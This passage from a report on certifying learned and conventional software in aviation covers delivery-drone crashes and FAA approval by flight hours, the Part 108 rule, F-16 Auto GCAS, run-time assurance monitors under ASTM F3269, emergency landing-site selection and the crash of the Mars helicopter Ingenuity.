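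Zipline says it ran millions of simulated scenarios and checked the system against tens of thousands of flight-test encounters with hired pilots. It also flew the microphones on some delivery drones without letting the system control the aircraft. Popular Science reports that engineers compared what the system would have done with what it should have done. This kind of trial exposes false alarms under real conditions at no risk, but it yields few close encounters, so the hired pilots were necessary. The account in sUAS News gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or risk ratio, so an outsider cannot compare the system with the cameras. The acoustics firm SARA, which was suing Zipline over a patent, disputed that account of the technology's origins.

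### What the GAO found

By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight. GAO found that every type of sensor it compared had been approved at least once, including a combination of ADS-B and microphones, but most waivers relied on receiving ADS-B. Department of Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not reliable, partly because it cannot detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Accident investigators had attributed five drone incidents since 2006 to collisions with crewed aircraft. That small number reflects how little drones have flown out of sight as well as how safe they are.

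Groups representing private pilots want every drone to carry a second sensor to detect non-cooperative aircraft. One drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision more dangerous. The sensor would also make collisions rarer, so the objection holds only if the added harm from each collision outweighs the reduction in risk. Nobody can settle this without a measured risk ratio for the sensor. FAA officials said they have no current standards for the detect-and-avoid systems in these applications and have to assess each one separately.

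The FAA eventually wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically, and its proposed rule of August 2025 would encourage this by changing who has right of way. GAO found that the agency had not set out the steps for including drones, and recommended that it define responsibilities, estimate costs and set technical milestones. The Department of Transportation agreed. Universal broadcasting would remove much of the need to find small aircraft in images, but it would make every drone depend on the same satellite signals. FAA officials told GAO that a camera, microphone or radar would still be useful if someone jammed or falsified GPS, which could affect every aircraft in the area at once.

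## Package delivery, where approval came through operating experience

Delivery drones already fly over American suburbs. The FAA let them start without the detailed software review that an airliner gets. It could accept other evidence, mainly hours of flight without a failure, because a drone carries nobody and a crash endangers only the few people underneath. This kind of evidence works for both learned and conventional software, but it cannot show very high reliability, and it loses much of its value when the software changes.

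Three of the main operators are Zipline, Wing (a sister company of Google) and Amazon's Prime Air. By November 2025, Zipline and Wing had together made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide (FLYING, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). A year later, Amazon said its drones were carrying nearly 6,000 packages a day (Mint, *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*).

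### How a delivery drone flies

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies on its wings at up to 73 mph and no higher than 400 ft to a customer within about 7.5 miles. It hovers there, drops a package of up to 5 lb from about 13 ft, then climbs and flies home. The aircraft can weigh up to 82 lb, and at full speed it has as much kinetic energy as the same weight would have after falling about 180 ft.

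Software flies the route while people on the ground supervise. Most of the flight needs only conventional navigation and control, but the drone must also detect things that no map shows. Amazon says its "best-in-class perception system" lets the drone steer around trampolines and clotheslines missing from satellite images, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. If weather, an obstacle or another aircraft interrupts the flight, Amazon's MK30 drone finds a clear spot and lands, which the company calls a safe contingent landing. Engineers normally use learned components to find people, animals and clotheslines in camera images, though neither CNN nor FLYING reports which parts of Amazon's system are learned.

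Zipline says it uses learned models to pick out the sound of other aircraft, as described in the previous section. Zipline and Wing also say that their drones (in Zipline's case, the newer model) stay high and lower the package on a line. This keeps the propellers away from most garden obstacles, so a mistake in detecting one should do less harm than it would to an MK30 hovering at 13 ft.

Whether to drop the package is a yes-or-no decision, so at some point a small change in the input must flip the output. A drone has an advantage over an aeroplane because it can nearly always abandon the drop safely. If a network scores how clear a garden is, designers can set the threshold high enough that either decision is acceptable near it, although the drone will then carry some packages home. Abandoning the drop helps less once the drone is low, because it still has to climb past whatever surrounds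 it.

### Flight hours in place of a software review

The FAA certifies such aircraft through a process called durability and reliability testing. The agency's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes it as the first defined path of its kind in the world. The applicant flies the drone for an agreed number of hours under the conditions it will meet in service. No failure during those hours may make the drone crash, go out of control, leave its planned area or make an emergency landing outside the places set aside for recovery. The applicant must also test any software that could affect safety, control its versions and keep a record of defects, but need not trace requirements to code or measure structural coverage.

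The process is only for low-risk drones. ASTM's *F3478-20* (2020), an industry standard for planning the test flights, defines these by their intended use and a limit on their kinetic energy. The FAA originally based the testing on how many people live under the flight path, and an example with invented numbers shows why. If a falling drone endangers anyone within 10 m², about one crash in 100 hits somebody in a suburb with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre. Over farmland with 10 people outdoors per square kilometre, it is one in 10,000. To keep the risk at one person hit per million flight hours, the drone may fail once in 10,000 hours over the suburb but once in 100 hours over the farmland. By the 3/*p* rule from the first section, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 failure-free hours for the suburb and 300 for the farmland.

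In its final criteria for Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, the FAA (2022) replaced population density as the basis with the operating limits in the applicant's own plan. Such a plan works much like an operational design domain. Amazon's, for example, did not seek approval to fly the MK27 in known icing. The agency has also issued final *Airworthiness Criteria* for Zipline's Sparrow and for Wing's Hummingbird (2024). These documents set the terms of a test that the company still has to pass. In September 2022, Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to earn a type certificate this way.

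Operators have not had to wait for a certificate, because the FAA can exempt a company from particular rules on stated conditions and can waive parts of its small-drone rules. Amazon's MK30s in Arizona flew as commercial cargo aircraft under exemption 18601E, according to the accident record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes files from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. When considering an exemption, the FAA judges the whole operation, including routes, staff and ground procedures, so a weak detector can be acceptable if something else keeps obstacles and traffic out of the aircraft's way.

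### What the hours can show

If an average delivery flight takes ten minutes, Amazon's 6,000 packages a day amount to about 1,000 flight hours per day. The table uses that figure to show how long the fleet would need to fly to demonstrate different failure rates, and how many drones it would lose at each rate.

| Losses per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for Amazon's fleet | Drones lost per year at this rate |
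|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 365 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years | 1 every 3 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 1 every 2,700 years |

A 3,000-hour test therefore helps screen out bad designs, but a fleet of this size would have a crash every day if its drones were only just reliable enough to deserve to pass. The test can also penalize good designs. A drone that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

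Delivery drones don't need to meet the one-in-a-billion failure rate expected of airliners, because most drone crashes hurt nobody. But the acceptable rate depends on the size of the fleet. FLYING reports that Amazon aims for 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, or about 83 million flight hours. At one loss per million hours, Amazon would have about 83 crashes a year. If one in a hundred hit somebody, as in the suburban example, about one person would be hit each year.

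Those rates cover all causes of failure. Every flight hour tests a motor or a battery, but an obstacle detector is tested only when there is an obstacle. If a drone meets a non-broadcasting aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 hours (another invented figure), a 3,000-hour test contains about three such encounters. Avoiding all three shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than 63% of such encounters.

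Repeating the same flights adds even less. Suppose one garden in 50 has a low cable across it, and the company picks 20 gardens at random for its tests. The chance that none of the 20 has a cable is 67%, and in that case no number of deliveries to them will test cable detection. For a learned component, the number of different gardens matters more than the number of flight hours.

Engineers can stage the rare situations instead, and the FAA's criteria require applicants to demonstrate certain functions as well as fly the hours. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes one such test, which Amazon ran in February 2025 at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The testers put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it, and hit the cart. The aircraft came to rest on the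 ground, then unexpectedly took off again, began to oscillate, and crashed.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. The drone detected the other aircraft, but it either failed to detect the cart or descended despite detecting it. The investigators did not identify which happened, or whether the function was learned. The airframe had flown 75 hours, and ordinary deliveries might have gone on for years without another drone overhead and a cart below at the same time.

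### After a software update

Each software update restarts the count of flight hours. If Amazon updated its software monthly, each version would accumulate only about 30,000 hours, and those hours alone could not support a claim of a loss rate below one per 10,000 hours.

When conventional software is updated, the developer can often argue that most of the earlier evidence is still valid, because traceability shows which functions use the changed code and the others can keep their test results. Retraining a network usually changes all of its weights, so no part of it can keep its earlier results. The developer can run the new network on recordings from earlier flights and check where its outputs differ. But if the new network would have steered the aircraft differently, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen next.

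Gradual release limits the damage from a bad update but also slows the collection of evidence. Collecting 3,000 flight hours takes 300 days if Amazon installs the update on 1% of its fleet, and three days if it installs it on every drone. Updating every drone at once, however, exposes all customers to any fault in the update.

Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed in December 2024 during tests of a software update at Pendleton. According to a Bloomberg report republished in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone cut power to all six propellers at 217 ft, and the second did the same at 183 ft four minutes later. Faulty readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, had caused the software to register that the drones had landed. The NTSB attributed the loss of engine power to an improper altitude indication from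 a recent software update, according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

These accounts don't suggest that a learned component was involved. Lidar calculates distance from the travel time of light, and a programmer can write a few lines of code to stop the propellers after landing. Even so, counting flight hours would not have revealed the failure, because the earlier flights used an earlier version of the software.

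The trigger is less certain than the cause. Claims Journal cites NTSB documents saying that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but FLYING says that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg's sources also believed that backup sensors on the MK27, which Amazon left off the MK30, would probably have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that reporting misleading, according to Futurism's *Droning On*, and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. Amazon is right that nobody can be certain, but the drone's status has to change abruptly to "landed", and a mistaken change at 217 ft destroys the aircraft. That is a strong argument for requiring confirmation from a second, different sensor before the propellers stop, such as a barometer or a switch that closes under the drone's weight.

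The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March 2025, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025). A spokesperson said that Amazon now used several sensor inputs. Amazon had suspended deliveries in January and resumed them in April. It attributed the pause mainly to another altitude-sensing problem, which it had found only after starting service in the Arizona desert, where dust interfered with the sensors. Testing in Oregon could not have revealed this problem if the air there was clean.

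### Cranes and cables

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews scanned for obstacles from rooftops twice a day, and found none that morning at about 6:58. The crane's crew raised it to about 197 ft between 7:30 and 8:00. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 ft. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49, about 150 ft short of the crane, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The second drone left the depot seven minutes later. Both drones' batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt in the collisions.

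The factual report reproduced by NTSB Reports gives no probable cause and does not mention whether either drone detected the crane. Amazon told CNN that its internal review had found no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. If the perception system was meant to detect cranes, it failed twice in nine minutes. Amazon's two statements can both be true only if the drones were never meant to detect a crane while cruising. In that case no learned component failed, and the route's safety depended on a scan that could be hours old, although a crew can raise a crane in half an hour.

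The 3/*p* rule treats each hour as an independent trial, but the Oregon and Arizona losses both came in pairs. Drones running the same software on the same route in the same weather keep repeating a failure until someone grounds them.

MK30 drones have hit cables at least twice while climbing away from a delivery. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, one clipped an internet cable and made a safe contingent landing with damaged propellers. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable after delivering to a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and crashed onto the garage next door. According to the FAA's preliminary report, it also became entangled in power lines.

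Investigators have not published a cause for either strike. The most likely cause is that the perception system, which probably includes a learned component, missed the cable. Cables are hard to see from a distance. In the previous section's example camera, a cable 1 cm thick covers about 6 pixels at 4 m but less than 1 pixel at 30 m. Before each strike, however, the drone had descended past the cable safely. A conventional rule could make the drone climb back along the path it had just descended, which would avoid the cable unless wind or navigation error pushed the drone sideways.

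In February 2026 an MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, a few weeks after Amazon began deliveries there. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports that the drone was in vertical flight and that Amazon was investigating the cause. Like the cable strikes and the collision with the cart, this crash happened close to the ground, where the drone spends only a small part of each flight. Deliveries are therefore a better unit than flight hours for measuring operating experience with obstacle detection.

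Amazon says its drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If that means 300,000, the two crashes in Richardson and Huntington Woods amount to one per 150,000 deliveries, or about one per 25,000 flight hours. The true rate may be higher, since the press does not hear of every crash and the NTSB does not investigate them all. The agency declined to investigate the Waco strike, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that it is investigating the Huntington Woods crash in Michigan. All these cases involve Amazon, but ranking the three companies by safety would require comparable counts of crashes and flight hours for each.

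### Part 108 and the right of way

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. It would replace much of the case-by-case system of exemptions and waivers. The manufacturer would declare, with supporting tests, that the drone's design meets industry standards the FAA has accepted. The drone would not need a type certificate. How much anyone finds out about a machine-learned component would depend largely on those standards. The detect-and-avoid standard from the previous section, for example, lets developers decide how to calculate the tracking probability it requires.

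Under the proposal, drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. The dispute is over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast by ADS-B or an approved alternative, which would have to give way to drones in many places. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* lists the exceptions: aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, those in the controlled airspace around busier airports (classes B and C), and those over the most densely populated areas.

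This would remove much of the need for learned detectors. A receiver for broadcasts is conventional equipment, and over open country the glider pilot would have to spot the drone, so the drone would not need to find the glider by camera or sound. At the closing speed of 120 m/s used earlier, a drone 2 m across is 1,440 m away 12 seconds before a collision, and looks as wide as a 1.4 mm bead held at one metre. Giving the drone priority doesn't make it easier to see, so the rule reduces the risk only if more crewed aircraft start to broadcast.

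The first comment period drew about 3,100 submissions, more than half of them about right of way, according to the AVweb reports *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* and *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued in its response that two drones hitting one crane within minutes indicated a systemic problem. The FAA reopened comments from 28 January to 11 February 2026 to ask about devices that make aircraft electronically visible, including portable ones for aircraft without installed ADS-B. It refused a request for more time.

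The final text went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. That month Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that the published proposal was "very much what's coming" (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). He said the department had taken longer over this rule to avoid tying it to particular technologies. On 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline, the text was still under review, so operators continued to fly under their exemptions and waivers.

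## Terrain following and terrain recognition

Because hills, unlike cranes, do not move, an aircraft can carry a stored elevation map and check its path against it in flight. Since 2014 the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used such a map to pull F-16 fighters out of dives that their pilots had failed to stop. Auto GCAS contains no learned component, but engineers used it as a model for safeguards on functions that nobody can fully verify, including learned ones.

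### Three tasks that involve the ground

Terrain following means holding a set height above the ground. The flight computer reads the elevation ahead from a stored map or measures it by radar, then commands each climb early enough to clear the next high point. Military aircraft have done this since the 1960s. A network trained by reinforcement learning might do less unnecessary climbing and use less fuel, and with a camera it might account for trees and wires missing from the map. But its training reward has to assign a numerical penalty to a crash, as the ACAS Xu table does to a collision, so the network may fly with a slightly higher risk of crashing to stay lower or save fuel.

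Terrain-referenced navigation locates the aircraft by matching the ground below to a map, which is useful when GPS fails. In the classic version, which needs no camera, a radar altimeter measures height above the ground, other instruments measure height above sea level, and the difference is the ground's elevation. Suppose three successive elevations are 360, 390 and 345 m. If the map shows 361, 388 and 347 m along one possible track and 340, 345 and 350 m along another, the aircraft is almost certainly on the first.

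The precision of the calculated position depends on the slope of the ground. An elevation error of 5 m shifts the position by about 50 m where the ground rises 1 m in 10, and by 500 m where it rises 1 m in 100. Over a flat plain, the elevation readings fit every track equally well. A network that matches camera images to satellite pictures could use roads and field boundaries there, but snow or a harvest can change how the ground looks without changing its elevation.

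The third task is to recognise what the aircraft is flying over, for example to choose a landing site after an engine failure. An elevation map gives the slope of a site but cannot show whether people are standing on it. Machine learning can add the most in this task, but its output is also the hardest to monitor because there is the least other data to check it against.

### How Auto GCAS takes control

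Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such accidents. Auto GCAS works against them in a repeating cycle, which Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, break into functional steps:

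1. Sensors measure the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. The computer scans the stored map for relevant terrain and reduces it to a simple profile of heights.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with an allowance for error. On the F-16 the recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5g.
4. It compares that path with the terrain profile plus a safety buffer.
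5. If the two meet, it takes control, flies the recovery and notifies the pilot. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The third step lets the system wait so long. A pilot who deliberately dives at a hillside is on course to hit it for many seconds, but the system does not intervene while the predicted recovery still clears the ground.

The designers measured this margin as "time available", which is zero when a recovery started now would just scrape the ground. In 1995, researchers tested how small the margin could be by having pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The study led to a limit of 1.5 seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). If the system takes over with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so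 the takeover is not a nuisance.

An F-16 diving at 300 m/s and 60 degrees loses about 1,080 m in a 5g pull-up, if its speed stays constant and its wings are already level. Each second of delay adds another 260 m to the loss. A recovery that starts 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment therefore clears the ground by about 390 m.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

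### Why preventing collisions comes last

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's top-level requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. (Slides by Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, word the second as "Do Not Impede the Pilot".)

The "do no harm" rule keeps the system from acting during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the inertial unit gave a wrong attitude, for instance, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The "do not interfere" rule keeps the system from acting during landings. It is also why the pilot has an off switch and a second mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

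Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, though it looks odd for a collision-avoidance system. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. A version that could stop 99.5% of impending crashes but led one pilot in ten to switch it off would prevent only about 90% of them.

The order does not transfer directly to an aircraft without a pilot. When a sensor fails and Auto GCAS does not intervene, the pilot is still flying. If a learned component is flying instead, a monitor that does not intervene leaves that component without a safeguard.

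### The record

On an undated page, AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, one more of each than in its earlier report. The Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and it also went into the F-35 in 2019. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 accidents in which a pilot flies into the ground.

Air Combat Command reports that testing, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the rule used earlier for flight hours, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 560 fly-ups, but only for dives like those tested. Such tests give far more evidence per flight than ordinary flying would, because every dive requires the system to work.

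### From guarding a pilot to guarding a network

A pilot, like a neural network, cannot be verified line by line. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) uses ground collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the "unassured function". A licence is some evidence of competence, but it does not cover every way a person can fail. Auto GCAS calculates whether the aircraft can still escape, without modelling what the pilot intends, so the calculation is the same if a neural network is flying.

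The general form is the Simplex arrangement from the first section, in which a trusted backup controller protects an untrusted one. Its central idea is that a state is safe only if the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which is already unsafe because braking cannot prevent the crash.

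In one common version, the monitor checks each command before the aircraft carries it out:

1. Calculate where the aircraft will be a moment later if it obeys the command.
2. From that point, simulate the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a state that the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a circle at a safe height, pass the command on.
4. Otherwise, fly the backup manoeuvre.

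If the aircraft has a workable escape path at the start, it always has one, because the monitor passes a command only when an escape path will remain after it. Otherwise, the aircraft follows the path that the previous check found. This holds even if the main controller issues random commands, provided that the simulation matches the real aircraft. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center have worked on formally verifying this arrangement.

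According to Hobbs and colleagues, even the backup controller can be a network, provided that the monitor checks each path it proposes. If the network fails to find a new path, the aircraft uses the last one that passed the check.

Another type of filter changes the command only as much as safety requires, so its intervention grows gradually near a limit. This avoids the abrupt switch and the chattering that can follow, but it needs more computation. It also cannot remove the jumps that the second section showed are unavoidable, such as the jump between passing left and passing right.

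### What the monitor watches

A monitor can cover the whole system or be tightly coupled to the function it guards. Auto GCAS is a system-level monitor because it tracks the aircraft's motion regardless of its cause. A tightly coupled monitor checks the function's output directly, for example by rejecting a pitch command that would overstress the wings. It can catch an error before the aircraft moves, but only if the designers can state what a wrong output looks like. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe both variants in *ASTM F3269*, and the standard allows either or a mixture.

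The standard, first published in 2017, specifies four trusted parts around the untrusted function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor determines which function should be in control, a switch carries out that decision, and one or more recovery functions can take over from the untrusted one. The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner boundary triggers a recovery, and crossing the outer one means the arrangement has failed. The gap between them must be wide enough to cover everything from the sensor's delay to the end of the recovery manoeuvre.

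The designer must also calculate the conditions in which the protection works, which the standard calls coverage:

coverage = (all points where some recovery function works) ∩ (all points where some monitor works)

The aircraft may use the system only inside this set. If the monitor works at any height above 30 m but the recovery needs 100 m, coverage starts at 100 m. The formula does not record which hazard each monitor detects, so the designer should apply it separately to terrain, traffic and airspace boundaries. Otherwise a point could look covered because it has a traffic monitor and a terrain recovery, even though the two do not work together.

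The guard must meet the assurance level of the function it protects, as Nagarajan and colleagues confirm. In return, the developer can change the learned function after certification with less new paperwork. This would ease the retraining problem from the previous section, because the safety argument doesn't depend on the network's weights.

### The latest moment before a ridge

Suppose an unmanned aircraft flies level towards a ridge at distance *D* with speed *v*. It must gain height *h*, including a safety margin, and it climbs at rate *c*. The delay *τ* covers detecting the problem, switching control and starting the climb. If the forward speed stays the same, the monitor must switch within

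*t* = *D*/*v* − *h*/*c* − *τ*

An aircraft flying at 60 m/s reaches a ridge 3,000 m ahead in 50 seconds. Gaining 200 m at a climb rate of 10 m/s takes 20 of those seconds, and a delay takes another 2, which leaves 28 seconds. The table compares other obstacles at the same distance, with a margin of 50 m above each.

| What lies ahead | Height to gain | Latest moment to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge 150 m above the aircraft | 200 m | 28 s from now |
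| Same ridge, on a path 1 m to the side where the crest is 20 cm lower | 199.8 m | 28.02 s |
| Plateau 100 m above the aircraft, ending in a cliff at one side | 150 m | 33 s |
| Same plateau, on a path 1 m to the side that just misses the cliff | None | No switch needed |
| Mast 50 m above the aircraft | 100 m | 38 s |

On the smooth ridge, moving the aircraft one metre sideways changes the deadline for switching by a fiftieth of a second. At the cliff, the same move can put the aircraft on a path that needs a switch when the previous path didn't, and the deadline may already have passed. For example, if a gust moves the aircraft onto that path 10 seconds from the plateau, it should have started climbing 7 seconds earlier.

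Designers can prevent this by checking the highest ground in a corridor around the path, say 100 m to each side. The deadline still jumps when the cliff enters the corridor, but the aircraft still has 100 m to turn away. A wider corridor makes the system climb more often for cliffs that the aircraft would have passed safely.

If the mast is missing from the map, the monitor can't set a deadline for avoiding it until a sensor detects it. A sensor with a range of 500 m detects it about 8.3 seconds before impact, which is 3.7 seconds too late for the aircraft to climb over it. But a turn at 3 degrees per second, after the same 2-second delay, moves the aircraft about 62 m sideways, which is enough unless the mast's guy wires reach that far. The F-16 uses a single powerful pull-up. For aircraft that climb less well, such as small drones and cargo aircraft, engineers have designed versions with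 three or more manoeuvres. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still avoid a collision, then fly it.

### Several monitors on one aircraft

An aircraft with no pilot needs protection from hazards besides the ground. *Initial considerations of a multi-layered run time assurance approach* (Hook, Skoog and colleagues, 2018) sets out a design for unpiloted aircraft that grew out of work on ground collision avoidance. According to Nagarajan and colleagues' summary, the paper classifies the basic flying tasks that a machine would have to take over. The research behind it, NASA's Traveler project, produced the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA).

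EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard, including terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, as well as a system for forced landings. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one that covers everything, because each is easier to verify. Two monitors may then command different manoeuvres at once. A set of fixed rules, which NASA named the Moral Compass, gives control to the monitor whose hazard has the worst consequence. In his slides, Skoog rates a mid-air collision as loss of life but a ground collision as loss of property, since nobody is on board, so the aircraft should risk hitting the ground to avoid an airliner.

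Flight tests began in May 2017. In one test with a 600 ft obstacle and a no-fly zone, control passed between route following, boundary protection and ground collision avoidance. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that the project later moved much of its testing to linked simulators because of the pandemic. Ancel (2024) describes more recent NASA flights in which a system independent of the untrusted autopilot assessed risk in real time and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

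Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft that handles one hazard at a time may clear a hill by climbing into forbidden airspace, even when another manoeuvre would have avoided both. Auto ICAS, an integrated system for fighters, considers ground and air collisions together and can find that manoeuvre, but it costs much more to develop.

According to NASA's description of the EVAA project, giving conventional layers authority over the learned ones should allow a lower level of certification for the learned parts. The FAA took an early interest, and Hook and Skoog sum up its reaction in their slides as "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". The first edition of F3269 followed from that contact.

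### Where the protection runs out

The terrain monitor needs accurate position and map data. If it uses the same position estimate as the rest of the aircraft, and that estimate comes from a learned component, one error can send the aircraft towards a hill and prevent the monitor from detecting it. The input manager can compare sensors and reject impossible values, but a plausible position that is 500 m wrong may pass. The monitor therefore needs a position source independent of the component it checks. It also needs a current map, though no elevation map would have contained the crane that the two delivery drones hit in Arizona.

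A safe alternative must also exist. An aircraft above open ground can nearly always climb, but a heavily loaded one in a narrow valley may be unable to climb over the end or turn round. The monitor therefore has to act before the aircraft enters the valley, while the flight still looks normal. After an engine failure, the aircraft may have no safe state to return to and may only be able to choose where to come down.

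A good monitor also cannot make up for a bad controller. Suppose a learned terrain follower heads for the ground once in 1,000 flight hours. A monitor that stops 98% of these cases leaves one crash per 50,000 hours. To reach one crash per billion hours, the monitor could miss only one case in a million. The 98% claimed for Auto GCAS is valuable because pilots need rescuing far less often than that learned terrain follower would. The ASTM standard advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed main function. It also advises them to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, since a needless pull-up, like a needless turn, can take the aircraft towards other traffic.

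Hobbs and colleagues would leave out run-time assurance if a simple controller is enough or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. The extra parts add cost and can also fail.

### Choosing a place to land

To find an emergency landing site, a learned component typically segments a camera image, labeling each pixel as grass, water, road, roof, person and so on. Conventional software then looks for a large enough patch of suitable pixels that the aircraft can reach.

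Even a fairly accurate network can often choose unsafe landing sites where few safe ones exist. Suppose a hypothetical network recognises 90% of clear patches of ground but also labels 1% of unsafe ones as clear. In open country with 100 clear patches out of 1,000, it finds 90 of them and adds 9 unsafe ones, so a random choice from its list is unsafe 9% of the time. In a city with only 5 clear patches out of 1,000, it finds 4 or 5 and adds about 10 unsafe ones, so a random choice is unsafe more than two-thirds of the time. Accuracy on test images is therefore a poor guide to landing safety unless the mix of ground below the actual route is also known.

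As the drone descends, it sees a landing site in more detail but can reach fewer alternatives. With the example camera from the section on detecting aircraft, a person half a metre wide covers about 10 pixels from a height of 120 m and 29 pixels from 40 m. If the drone glides 10 m forward for each metre of descent, from a height of 120 m it can reach sites up to 1,200 m away, but from 40 m it can reach only those within 400 m. The designers have to decide at what height the drone stops looking for a better site.

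Run-time assurance protects terrain recognition less well than it protects terrain following. A terrain monitor can compare the aircraft's path with a map, but a monitor that checked for people on the landing site would have to recognise people, which is the same task it is supposed to check. A stored list of parks and fields that surveyors have approved provides a useful conventional check. It can rule out a roof or a motorway, but it cannot detect people in an approved park.

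### Ingenuity's last flight

The crash of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity shows that visual navigation can fail even when it has no learned component. Ingenuity's software tracked visual features on the ground across images from a downward-looking camera. It calculated the helicopter's speed over the ground from the movement of these features and the helicopter's height. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* explains that the engineers built the system for five flights over flat ground with plenty of pebbles.

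The 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was over steep, almost featureless sand ripples. According to Gizmodo's *The First Helicopter Crash on Mars*, the helicopter climbed to 12 m and was back on the ground after 32 seconds with severely damaged rotor blades. In December 2024, SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first chief pilot, gave the root cause as "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep local slopes. Inertial sensors can bridge a short gap in tracking, but their small errors add up, and a helicopter with a wrong estimate of its speed can touch down while still moving sideways.

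Nothing in the system was trained, so better training could not have fixed the problem. A learned tracker might have used fainter texture and so coped with some ground where Ingenuity's tracker failed. But if the image of the sand looks the same after the helicopter has moved, no method can recover the movement from it, just as an altimeter cannot locate an aircraft over a flat plain. A network might even have made the problem harder to notice by producing a confident estimate anyway, whereas a programmed tracker can count its features and report that too few remain. That warning would have helped only if Ingenuity had another way to measure its speed, or better ground within reach.

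## Landing by camera, the study by the FAA and Daedalean

A runway is an easier visual target than an unfamiliar field or the surface of Mars because it has straight edges, standard markings, and dimensions that can be stored in a database. If a learned component finds the edges in a camera image, conventional software can calculate the aircraft's position.

Airliners usually get landing guidance from an instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio transmitters beside the runway. I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot* explains that large airports have this equipment but private pilots at smaller airports do without it. Satellite navigation reaches every runway, but an outage or a jammer can cut it off. A camera needs no equipment on the ground and fails for different reasons than a satellite receiver, so it could serve as a backup. It can't replace an ILS in fog, because it has to see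 the runway.

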